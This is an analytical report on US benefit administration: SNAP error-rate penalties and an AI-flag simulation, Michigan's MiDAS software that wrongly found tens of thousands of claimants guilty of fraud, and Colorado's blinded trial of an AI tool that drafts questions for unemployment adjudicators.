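USDA could already penalise a state if its error rate was above the national average and other conditions were met. Maryland had rates of 35.6%, 19% and 13.6% in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and was penalised $28 million for the three years, according to CBS News' *Maryland wrongly paid SNAP benefits to $2M lottery winner*. The 2025 budget law, H.R. 1, goes further by requiring states with a rate of 6% or more to pay part of the benefits from 1 October 2027, the start of fiscal year 2028.

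The national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments, according to USDA (2026). It was 10.93% the year before. The table combines the law's cost shares from the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) with a count of states from Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026).

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States at this rate in fiscal 2025 | Yearly bill per $1 billion of benefits |
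|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 | None |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 | $50 million |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 | $100 million |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 | $150 million |
| 13.33% or more | 15%, after a delay | 6 and Washington, D.C. | None at first |

The amount a state owes jumps at each error-rate threshold. A state that issues $1 billion a year at an error rate of exactly 6% owes $50 million. If it had corrected another $100,000 of wrong payments, its rate would have been 5.99% and it would have owed nothing. The sampling margin is about a hundred times larger than that difference, so two equally accurate states could easily owe very different amounts. As of October 2026, USDA had not issued rules on how it would apply the thresholds, and the Congressional Research Service assumed that USDA would use the estimated rate without allowing for the margin.

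The delay for states with the highest error rates can favor a less accurate state over a more accurate one. Georgia's rate was 15.2%, high enough to postpone its payments for at least a year, according to Homan (2026) in *Georgia’s SNAP payment errors could cost the state millions of dollars*. Maryland's lower rate of 13.08% does not qualify it for a delay. Iowa Public Radio's *Farm Bill proposal fails in U.S. Senate ag committee* (2026) reports that Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota complained that states with higher error rates "get off scot-free" for two years. Supporters of the law also object to the delay. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* recommends that Congress keep the 2027 deadline but repeal the delay, citing a whistleblower's allegation in Maryland and reporting from New Mexico as signs that the delay may encourage officials to keep rates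 high.

A state's share for fiscal year 2028 depends on the lower of its 2025 and 2026 rates. In later years, it depends on the rate from three years before. The law passed near the end of fiscal year 2025, so that year's rates mostly reflect work states did before the new penalties existed, as APHSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) points out. In early December 2026, Congress was still debating whether to delay the start by one or two years.

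### Simulating checks before payment

Errors caught before payment do not count towards the payment error rate. Preauthorisation review is a form of supervisory review in which an experienced member of staff checks a caseworker's decision before the state issues benefits. No state has enough staff to check every decision, so in November 2026 Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of choosing which ones to check.

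Many states use risk scores, which rank cases by their chance of containing an error. A statistical model calculates the scores from features such as household size, income, housing costs and the time since the last approval. Reviewers start with the riskiest cases, but have to search each one for an error that may not be there.

With AI flags, a large language model would read every file before payment, compare the documents with the caseworker's entries, the calculations and the state's written policy, and point the reviewer to specific discrepancies. It couldn't flag income missing from the documents. In the combined method, reviewers would check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

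The simulation used USDA's public quality control records for fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on the first two years and tested it on the third, in 48 states and Washington, D.C. The risk model ranked actual cases with known errors, but the simulation did not run a language model on any case files. Instead, Chohlas-Wood used the recorded cause of each error to judge whether AI could have detected it, then assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the detectable errors and that 80% of its flags would be correct. The simulation also assumed that reviewers would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors. Without a flag, they would spend ten minutes on each part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.

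These assumptions largely determine which method takes less time per correction. A flag leads to a correction 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so one correction takes 5/0.64, or about 8 minutes. If one in five ordinary checks examined a part of the case that contained an error, one correction would take 10/(0.2 × 0.5), or 100 minutes.

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started with payment error rates of 6% or more. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. AI flags alone did not bring Massachusetts below 6% because too many of its errors were kinds that Chohlas-Wood assumed AI couldn't detect. The costs include reviewers' time but not building the software or connecting it to a state's systems.

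Chohlas-Wood then changed the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Main value | Alternatives | Cost of risk scores alone, as a multiple of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check a flag | 5 minutes | 2.5 or 10 minutes | 8.0 or 4.2 |
| Time for an ordinary check | 10 minutes | 5 or 20 minutes | 3.5 or 14.0 |
| Success of an ordinary check | 50% | 80% or 90% | 2.8 or 2.5 |

In every test, the combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions. Lowering the detection rate from 80% to 60% reduced the number of jurisdictions that reached the target from 26 to 25 for the combination and from 19 to 17 for AI flags alone. But Chohlas-Wood didn't vary the share of flags that are right. If only one flag in five were right, a correction would take reviewers 31 minutes instead of 8.

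The simulation also seems to allow too much time for an ordinary check. It assumed 20 minutes to check earned and unearned income, but Chohlas-Wood cites a case study in which a state's experienced caseworkers checked both in under five minutes per case. The cost multiple was proportional to the length of an ordinary check, so it would be a little under two at 2.5 minutes for each type of income, provided that such quick checks still corrected half of the errors. The cost of building and running the AI system might then determine which method is cheaper.

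The public records also make the target easier to reach because they leave out households found to be ineligible. This gave a lower error rate than the official figure in 52 of 53 jurisdictions. In the official figures for fiscal year 2025, 41 states and Washington, D.C. had error rates of 6% or more, compared with the 27 jurisdictions in the simulation.

### Early results from states

Chohlas-Wood calls generative AI's ability to find SNAP errors largely unproven and suggests comparing its flags with human assessments of the same files before running pilots. The results states have reported so far come mainly from extra staff, better data and simpler software.

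Indiana has the closest equivalent of preauthorisation review. It funded 65 posts for a central team that checks additional cases before payment, and added alerts to its eligibility system for common problems such as unreported changes in income. According to the Cato Institute, its payment error rate fell from 9.77% in fiscal year 2025 to a preliminary 6.06% in 2026. Arizona's rate fell from 10.80% to 6.48% after it began continuously checking recipients' income against wage data from employers and set up a call centre partnership to handle changes in their circumstances.

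The figures are encouraging, but they don't show how much each measure contributed. Indiana introduced the team and the alerts together. Cato also chose these states because they reported the most progress. Some of the improvement may have had a common cause, since 38 states and Washington, D.C. reported lower preliminary rates than the year before. The figures cover only the months to June, and USDA hasn't yet verified them. If Indiana's 6.06% stands, the state will owe 5% of its benefit costs for exceeding the threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

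A state could measure the effect of AI flags by randomly choosing which cases receive them and comparing the two groups' error rates in its quality control sample. The usual sample would detect only a large effect. With 470 cases in each group and errors spread as in the earlier example, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points. The state could confirm a fall like Indiana's, but it would need to review about five times as many cases to confirm a one-point improvement.

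### How a large penalty changes the measure

States have distorted this measure before, when the penalties were smaller. USDA's Office of Inspector General found that they used consultants and error review committees to reduce the errors that reviewers had identified, instead of improving their decisions. Its *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* also recommended that reviewers apply the tolerance only after finding everything wrong with a case. Otherwise, a household with two $40 errors in the same direction could pass as correct even though its payment was off by $80. USDA published no error rates for fiscal years 2015 and 2016 because it was concerned about the quality of the data, and it reviewed the systems in all 50 states during that pause.

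The incentive is now much stronger. State and local government associations estimate that cost sharing could average $218 million per state each year, according to Roll Call's *Democrats offer farm bill amendments to roll back SNAP changes* (2026). That is nearly eight times Maryland's combined penalties over three years.

Some responses are what the law's supporters hoped for. Virginia is funding a 14-person team to find and correct payment errors before federal reviewers sample the cases. The corrections help all the affected families, including those whose cases are never sampled. This work would make the measured error rate misleading only if staff could predict which cases reviewers would pick and concentrated on those.

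Virginia has also stopped accepting applicants' own statements of their income and expenses. Stricter proof requirements should prevent some errors that neither a caseworker nor an AI tool could see in the file. They also make it easier for eligible people to be refused over missing paperwork. A cleaner with three employers, for example, must now collect payslips from each. If she misses the deadline and is refused, the state avoids a possible payment error. Her refusal can count only in the case and procedural error rate, which does not affect the state's share of benefit costs.

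The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that opposes the law, argues that states are already restricting access to lower their error rates. Latina Lista's *If Food Security Is National Security, Why Is Trump Handing the Bill* (2026) reports the group's estimate that average enrolment in fiscal year 2026 will be about 4.5 million lower than the year before. The Congressional Budget Office had projected a fall of 2.8 million. The larger fall is consistent with CBPP's argument but doesn't prove it, because the same law extended work requirements to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents of children over 14, and the forecast may have underestimated their effect.

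Some states may do more than tighten paperwork. In an APHSA survey, nearly 30% of states said the costs could force them to narrow eligibility, and 11% named leaving SNAP as a potential risk, according to Common Dreams' *'Unconscionable': Outrage as GOP Farm Bill Omits Plan*.

Falling enrolment can lower the error rate even if no decision becomes more accurate. Suppose households with steady wages have an error rate of 4%, households with irregular work have one of 16%, and each group receives half of the benefits. The state's rate is 10%. If many of the irregular workers give up and their share of benefits falls to a third, the rate becomes

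(2/3) × 4% + (1/3) × 16% = 8%

The state's share of benefit costs would fall from 15% to 10%. An analyst can correct for the change in the mix of households by giving each type the same weight as in the earlier year, which returns the error rate in this example to 10%. USDA's public records include the household size, income and expenses needed for this. Without the correction, analysts cannot tell how much of a fall in the error rate comes from better decisions and how much from losing the families whose cases are hardest to get right.

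## Michigan's automated fraud findings in unemployment insurance

Every state must take part in an audit of unemployment insurance similar to the one for food assistance. Michigan did so throughout the 22 months in which its software wrongly found tens of thousands of people guilty of fraud. The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). It handles employers' unemployment taxes and claimants' benefits. Until August 2015, it also decided whether claimants had committed fraud, set the penalty and began collecting the money, often with no official involved.

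### From a wage record to a fraud finding

Claimants who earn money while receiving benefits have to report it week by week, and employers separately report what they paid. MiDAS compared the two records and, when they disagreed, sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had ten days to reply if they had chosen online messages and 14 if they used paper, according to a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a suit by five claimants.

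MiDAS decided cases using "logic trees", fixed chains of rules that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had written. If a claimant didn't answer the questionnaire, the result was a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also stated that any false information was unintentional. The software could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. The agency's older questionnaire had warned claimants that not replying would lead to a fraud finding, but the one it wrote for MiDAS did not.

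MiDAS usually made its fraud findings at night. Its notices demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and gave the claimant 30 days to appeal. After that, the software sent a demand for payment and intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could garnish wages. Patti Jo Cahoo didn't answer a questionnaire that arrived in her online account ten months after her benefits had ended. The agency charged her $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

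Some mismatches arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency sometimes spread them evenly over 13 weeks. For example, a warehouse worker might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight. Her employer would report $6,500, which averages $500 a week, so she would seem to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks when she earned nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaged income.

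Khadija Cole's record appears to be a product of this averaging rule. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from early April to the end of June 2014. It demanded that she repay $362 for each week, $4,706 in total, plus a penalty of four times that amount. Averaging would produce identical weekly figures, though a salaried employee could also earn the same amount every week.

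CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had recommended averaging only where the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an appeal ruling in the same suit, the claimants alleged a much broader practice, in which MiDAS automatically found fraud whenever someone reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned something.

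A mismatch could also arise from an honest attempt to follow the rules. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to get a weekly figure, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud, and it took her a year and a half to win her case.

### Deciding 62,784 cases again

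The state reviewed the findings in stages, so there are several sets of published figures. The best known comes from a 2016 review, in which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency decided that 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The agency then published partial results for cases with some staff involvement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

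| Review | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Partial results, May 2017 | Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final results, August 2017 | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final results, August 2017 | Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan reversed 93% of the automated fraud findings in unemployment insurance that it reviewed first, and 85% of all the fully automated findings. If the 40,195 fully automated findings include all 22,427 that were reviewed first, reviewers reversed about 74% of the rest.

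Reviewers reversed 44% of 22,589 findings with human involvement, not 44% of some 31,000, as is often claimed. The larger number comes from an earlier count. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 fraud cases in all, and subtracting the 22,427 already reviewed leaves about 31,200. Some of those probably had no human involvement either. Across both groups in the final results, reviewers reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 findings, or 70%.

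A claimant whose fraud finding is reversed no longer owes the penalty but may still have to repay benefits they weren't entitled to. The agency said that in most reversals the claimant had received too much but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants in the federal suit, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages and said it was a mistake. The agency had demanded $9,355 in benefits and $22,702 in penalties from her.

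Reviewers sometimes lacked the evidence to settle a case either way. In 72% of the reversals in the May 2017 figures, the agency had originally averaged a quarter's wages across its weeks. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have hidden earnings, so the reversal rate probably overstates how many people were innocent. The findings were still at least procedural errors, because the agency hadn't proved them. The agency may also have wrongly upheld findings against people it couldn't reach, since 15% of the reversals came after it had contacted the claimant and got new information.

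Michigan reviewed every unappealed fraud finding because each person needed a correct decision and, in some cases, a refund. A random sample of about 200 would have been enough to measure an error rate of 85% to within five points. VBA had only 29 faulty claims to correct after the Philadelphia audit. Michigan's refunds came to more than $20.8 million. The agency had demanded more than that, but in many cases it had collected none of the penalty. In the May 2017 figures, it owed refunds in only 13% of the reversals, and they averaged about $800.

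### What the gap between software and staff measures

Reviewers reversed 85% of the findings that software made alone and 44% of those that an investigator had handled. Investigators may account for some of the difference, since they can call an employer to learn which weeks a person worked. But the agency didn't assign cases to software or staff at random, so the cases themselves may also have differed.

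The software could finish a case by itself if the claimant never replied, whereas older questionnaires asked for handwritten answers that an employee had to enter. Suppose that 95% of findings based on silence were wrong and 35% of all others, no matter who made them. If silence accounted for five-sixths of the software's findings and 15% of the staff's, the error rates would be

Software: (5/6) × 95% + (1/6) × 35% = 85%

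Staff: 0.15 × 95% + 0.85 × 35% = 44%

These rates are invented, but they show that routing alone could produce the whole gap, even if the investigators added nothing.

Evidence from the lawsuit also suggests that human involvement sometimes meant very little. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they applied the same logic trees as the software. In Mendyk's case, an employee opened the file, and the software changed its status from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decision.

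Michelle Davison's file shows employees' names beside nearly every step. The post office had returned one of the agency's letters to her as undeliverable, and she gave the agency a new address in December 2014. Nobody sent the questionnaire again, and the agency found her guilty of fraud the next month. She won her appeal in 2017.

Wage averaging was involved in 72% of the reversals, which amounts to about a third of all the staff-involved cases reviewed by May 2017. Employees had approved these findings even though the averaging rule was unsound.

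CSG had advised the agency to have the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. But an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to override the software, which would have made agreeing easier. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. Under those conditions, a low override rate would have been weak evidence that the software was accurate.

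To measure what investigators contributed, the agency could have randomly assigned flagged cases to investigators or to the software, then had independent reviewers decide a sample of cases from each group. A state can also compare software with staff before the software affects anyone, as Colorado has done with AI and its unemployment caseworkers.

### What the federal audit could see

The federal audit, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, has covered payments in all states since 1988 and denials since 2001. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' rights organisation NELP, explains that the US Department of Labor uses the audit to find system-wide problems so that states can prevent future errors. The department's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes how each state draws random samples every week and trained investigators reconstruct the claims from verified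 information.

Most states sample 480 payments a year, and the ten with the smallest caseloads sample 360. Every state also samples 150 of each of three types of denial: monetary (past earnings), separation (how the job ended), and nonseparation (other issues). In the 2024 results, investigators completed about 98% of sampled cases, but they did not interview the claimant in 19% of payment cases and in 41% to 56% of denials.

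The payment sample could hardly detect MiDAS's wrong findings, because investigators check one week's payment and don't follow the claim afterwards. Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and the agency found fraud in May 2015. If investigators had sampled one of her payments, they would normally have closed the case long before then. According to Government Technology, MiDAS also searched for fraud in claims going back to 2007.

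Some fraud findings may have entered the sample of denials, since they also declared people ineligible, but the department's description leaves this unclear. If they did, investigators would have checked whether the claimant was eligible under the state's law and written policies. They would have had no reason to record an error when someone had received too much without meaning to, which was the most common reason for a reversal according to the agency.

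The audit could still have provided a useful comparison. Its investigators separate fraud from other overpayments and verify earnings with employers, so their results give an estimate of how much fraud a state's payments contain. A state that suddenly found many times more fraud than that would have had reason to check its findings. The comparison would have been rough for Michigan because MiDAS was also reviewing years of old claims.

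A separate sample of fraud findings would have been a better test. If reviewers had re-examined 20 random automated findings in the first month, at the 85% error rate they would have found about 17 errors on average. They would have had to look for evidence of intent, because using the agency's logic trees would have led them to confirm all 20.

### How long each warning took

Stephen Geskey, who led the agency's policy unit, later testified that he advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice went "unheeded". A March 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, also titled *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, records that testimony, but the court could not establish which director received the advice. The table lists the later signals by the number of months after MiDAS began operating in October 2013.

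| Date | Months | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 18 | The backlog of appeals peaks at more than 26,000 |
| August 2015 | 22 | Staff warn of too many fraud findings, and the agency stops automated ones |
| September 2015 | 23 | A federal official warns that an automated system may not decide fraud |
| November 2015 | 25 | The US Department of Labor reports that Michigan broke federal rules |
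| February 2016 | 28 | The state auditor reports on MiDAS |
| April 2016 | 30 | The state auditor criticises the notices to people accused of fraud |
| December 2016 | 38 | The 93% error rate becomes public |
| August 2017 | 46 | The state finishes deciding the cases again |

The appeals backlog is hard to interpret because it includes all kinds of unemployment appeals. The auditor's graph, described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), also starts before MiDAS.

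The auditor found that judges had upheld fraud findings in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency generally agreed with the audit. The federal court mentions an auditor's report from June 2015, so some of this information may have been available earlier. The press also covered complaints, including a year of FOX 17 reports on people who said they had done nothing wrong.

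Employees' warnings stopped the automated findings before any outside body had finished its work. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, later testified that she had known of no "issues" with the system beyond a hiccup here or there. In September 2015 she was still arguing to federal officials that their rules didn't limit automated decisions. The state reassigned her in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017).

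The system produced about 2,400 fraud findings a month, based on the 2016 count of 53,633 cases. If the agency had acted on the appeals backlog when it peaked, four months before the shutdown, it might have avoided nearly 10,000 of them.

### Why few people appealed

Claimants took 4,955 fraud findings through appeals, about 7% of the 67,739 that the state counted in August 2017. When the state reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70% of them. The low appeal rate was therefore a poor measure of the findings' accuracy.

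Claimants who had moved or no longer checked an old benefits account often missed both the agency's questionnaire and the notice of its fraud finding. The software found fraud when they didn't answer the questionnaire, and they didn't appeal because the notice went to the same address or account. Davison said she learned of the finding against her when the government took her tax refund. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports the auditor's conclusion that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. The notices also didn't mention that claimants could appeal late if they had a good reason.

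At least one claimant, Cahoo, did have notice. She admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and ignored letters in her account because she was no longer seeking benefits, which was careless but isn't evidence of fraud.

The notices also gave people little to argue against, because they explained why the agency thought it had overpaid but not why it thought the claimant had lied. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) calls this kind of failure opacity and distinguishes it from cases where people know the reason but can't get the evidence. Only 7% of the 168 legal disputes over algorithms that Stewart examined mainly involved opacity. Stewart attributes the low share to the fact that people who don't know why they lost may never sue.

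Appealing on time didn't necessarily prevent collection either. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman promptly protested a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. The agency took his tax refund the following June and didn't cancel the finding until the end of September, ten months after issuing it.

As in veterans' disability claims, the reversal rate covered only the decisions that people challenged. In Michigan, the rate in appeals (92%) happened to be close to the rate in the first re-decision (93%), perhaps because so many findings came from the same faulty rules. Nobody could have known this from the appeals alone, but a reversal rate that high was a strong reason to examine a random sample of the unappealed findings, which the agency could have done in weeks.

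### The lawsuits and the system today

The agency settled a federal suit in February 2017 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). It agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings. Michigan also passed a law that bans fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches.

Compensation took longer. Bauserman's lawyer filed his suit in 2015, and it reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In July 2022, the court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional right to due process. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports a $20 million settlement, separate from the earlier refunds.

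Dedyaev argues that welfare software drifts towards policing claimants because the money this saves is easy to count, and that reversing the drift takes far more effort. Michigan's finances fit the first part of the argument, as its fund for unemployment penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The second part fits less well. Turning MiDAS on took one administrative decision, and so did stopping its automated findings after 22 months. Undoing it took nine years and the settlement, but most of that time went on compensation.

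The five claimants in the *Cahoo* suit sued three contractors and 19 agency employees. By 2021 the remaining defendants were two supervisors, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, and two of the contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG. FAST had built MiDAS, and CSG had managed the project. Both companies argued that the agency had set the rules.

In June 2023, an appeals court granted the supervisors immunity, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. The four claimants still in the case had stopped receiving benefits before the fraud findings, and the agency had sent them notices before it took any money. The court reasoned that no earlier case clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, and it did not decide whether the notices violated the Constitution. The claims against the two contractors were still pending.

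MiDAS stayed in use after the automated findings stopped. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (December 2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency called the technology antiquated and promised to replace it. Officials now make the fraud findings, but software still helps decide which investigations to close. According to a state audit reported by the news site Michigan Capitol Confidential, the agency closed nearly all of its 300,000 fraud referrals after manual review between January 2020 and December 2022, or more than 8,000 a month. That figure shows how many cases the agency could process, but only an audit that re-decides the closed cases could show whether the reviewers were right.

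The audit also found about 800,000 open fraud investigations, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Withholding payment makes sense when an identity thief filed the claim, but it leaves genuine claimants under investigation with neither benefits nor a fraud finding to appeal.

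## Testing AI against unemployment caseworkers in Colorado

In Colorado, eight unemployment adjudicators, who decide whether people who have lost jobs qualify for benefits, worked on old claims for several weeks, using an AI tool in some weeks but not in others. Reviewers then judged the results without knowing which drafts had involved the tool. The test did not affect anyone's payments. Michigan, by contrast, learned how its automated fraud-detection system, MiDAS, performed from people it had accused of fraud.

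### Why fact-finding takes weeks

The claimant tells the state how the job ended, and the state asks the employer for its account. The adjudicator then decides whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they lost the job through no fault of their own. Checking earnings is mostly arithmetic, but deciding fault often depends on facts that neither side has supplied. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claimant who mentions worries about staffing and safety in passing. The adjudicator has to find out what the worries were and whether they are a legally acceptable reason for quitting. That means writing questions, waiting for replies and sometimes asking more, whereas a layoff that the employer doesn't dispute may need no questions.

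The work is also hard to learn. Colorado's labour and employment code runs to nearly 400,000 words, and a Californian adjudicator with 17 years in the job still called himself "the new guy". States therefore can't add staff quickly. When the pandemic began, new claims rose from 220,000 a week to more than 6 million, according to Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, who described the Colorado project for the US Department of Labor. Minnesota would have needed about 4,000 staff but had 1,500. After California hired people, some tasks took two to five times longer because experienced staff had to train the newcomers. Nationally, the share of first payments that arrived within three weeks fell from about 90% to nearly 50%.

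The staffing figures come from *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), which also describes how the federal government checks adjudicators. Besides the audit of payments and denials that Michigan took part in, each state has 60 to 100 of its eligibility decisions audited every quarter. Reviewers score each decision out of 100, deducting points for poor fact-finding, misapplied law and weak written reasons. A decision passes with 95 points, and a state is acceptable if 75% of its decisions pass. From 2010 to 2019, states met that standard only 52% of the time. For a state with a true pass rate of 75%, the margin of error on a sample of 100 is about 8.5 percentage points, so one quarter's result is weak evidence of whether the state has improved.

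### Decisions reserved for civil servants

In 1939, Congress required states to hire on merit because some had been filling their new benefit offices with political appointees. The people who decide claims must therefore be merit staff, meaning civil servants chosen for ability and protected from political pressure. This is a legal obstacle for a state that wants software to take over some of their work.

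In a January 2021 letter, the Department of Labor listed the tasks that only merit staff may do. They include advising a claimant about eligibility, analysing facts to decide a claim, making the decision, and supervising the people who do this work. The letter also barred automated systems from finding overpayments or fraud. Ho and colleagues think the list would rule out most automation, including chatbots that tell people whether they qualify. But in its 2012 handbook, the department acknowledges that some states decide certain issues automatically, and accepts this where the facts "lead to only one conclusion". A state with a backlog can therefore break the timely payment rules if it relies on staff, but using software risks breaking the staffing rules.

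The Colorado project stayed on the cautious side of this line. Zeichner and colleagues said it would support the "non-discretionary" parts of the job, such as identifying which claims need more facts. The finished tool went somewhat further, since choosing what to ask a claimant takes judgement, but an adjudicator still controlled every question and made every decision. Testing used closed claims, so it led to no new decisions and avoided the legal problem.

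### Building the tool inside the state's computers

Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) built the tool with the Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. RegLab's director, Daniel Ho, had also led the study of random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Colorado had a secure computing environment and managers willing to give up staff time. The data covered more than 3.3 million questions about how jobs had ended, from claims filed since January 2022, and none of the claimants' records left the state's systems.

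The researchers watched adjudicators at work before deciding what to build. Many adjudicators searched spreadsheets of their favourite questions, copied the ones they wanted into the case system and edited them to fit the claim. The tool replaces that routine with two language models. The first reads the claim and suggests topics, such as an "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks from these and can add instructions. The second model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

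To train the drafting model, the team needed examples of instructions paired with good questions. The old files held the questions but no instructions, so larger models wrote a plausible instruction for each set. The team relied on managers' opinion for its first definition of quality, using only files from adjudicators whom managers had named as among the most experienced. It then had a model tidy the wording and trained the final model on 46,000 examples.

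The privacy rules also limited the choice of model to those the state could run on its own machines, so both parts of the tool used a small version of Meta's LLaMA-3, an openly available model from 2024. Openly available models have improved greatly since then, so the trial's results don't apply to the tools a state could install today.

### Scoring work that has no right answer

Six members of Colorado's quality team and senior management compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send. The researchers used this method because there is no single correct questionnaire. A short one may miss the decisive fact, and a long one may burden a claimant who has already explained enough. A checklist would have required deciding in advance which of these faults matters more. Reviewers could mark a strong preference, a mild one or none, which the researchers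 converted to a scale from −2 to +2. An average near zero meant that reviewers favored neither kind of questionnaire overall.

The reviewers made 1,598 comparisons among questionnaires from four sources: adjudicators using the tool, adjudicators working alone, the tool working alone, and the adjudicator who had originally handled the claim. They didn't know which source each questionnaire came from. If an adjudicator had decided that a claim needed no questions, the reviewers compared that decision too.

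This method handles disagreement about values better than a checklist does, and blinding protects the results from reviewers' enthusiasm or hostility towards AI. But the scores only measure which questionnaire reviewers prefer. Both questionnaires could be inadequate, and the scores don't measure how often either would have led to a wrong decision on benefits.

### Eight adjudicators and 200 claims

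Adjudicators differ so much from one another that the team ruled out the simplest design, which was to give the tool to four people and compare them with four others. Two of the eight wrote clearly weaker questionnaires than their colleagues when working alone. A random split into two groups of four would have had a 3/7 (43%) chance of putting both in the same group, which would have made the tool look better or worse for reasons unrelated to it.

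In this crossover trial, each adjudicator handled ten old claims a week, alternating between weeks with the AI tool and weeks without it, with the starting condition chosen at random. This allowed each person's work with the tool to be compared with their own work without it. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without, so that reviewers could compare drafts for the same claim. All 200 claims came from people who had quit their jobs, and none had originally been assigned to an adjudicator in the trial. One adjudicator left partway through after a promotion, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

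The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, well within chance (p = 0.8). Adjudicators finished some easy claims faster, but on harder ones, editing used up the time saved. With eight adjudicators, a p-value of 0.8 implies a standard error of about 15 seconds, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a saving of 40 seconds to a loss of 30.

Questionnaires were slightly longer with the tool (4.3 questions versus 3.8), but adjudicators didn't contact more people. They asked for more information on 87% of claims with or without it. Reviewers saw no clear difference in quality between drafts written with and without the tool (p = 0.37).

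Adjudicators usually edited the software's drafts. They sent a draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1% of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the originals. This is a good sign, though the adjudicators had volunteered or been picked by managers, knew they were being studied, and had no backlog.

### How the tool could have looked like a success

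All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. Those survey answers alone would have been enough to recommend buying it, but only four adjudicators thought it saved them time.

Without a control group, the tool would have seemed to improve on Colorado's past work. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questionnaires the state had sent by 54% to 31%, with the rest tied. This result comes from only 90 comparisons and could be due to chance (p = 0.1), although Magesh and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. More importantly, adjudicators who worked without the tool also beat the historical questionnaires, by 56% to 26%, so something else about the trial had improved the work. The participants may have been better than average, the trial screen may have laid out the claim more clearly than the state's own system, or people may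 have taken more care because they were being studied.

The paper suggests that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions. But its results indicate that the model does slightly worse than that, since reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's.

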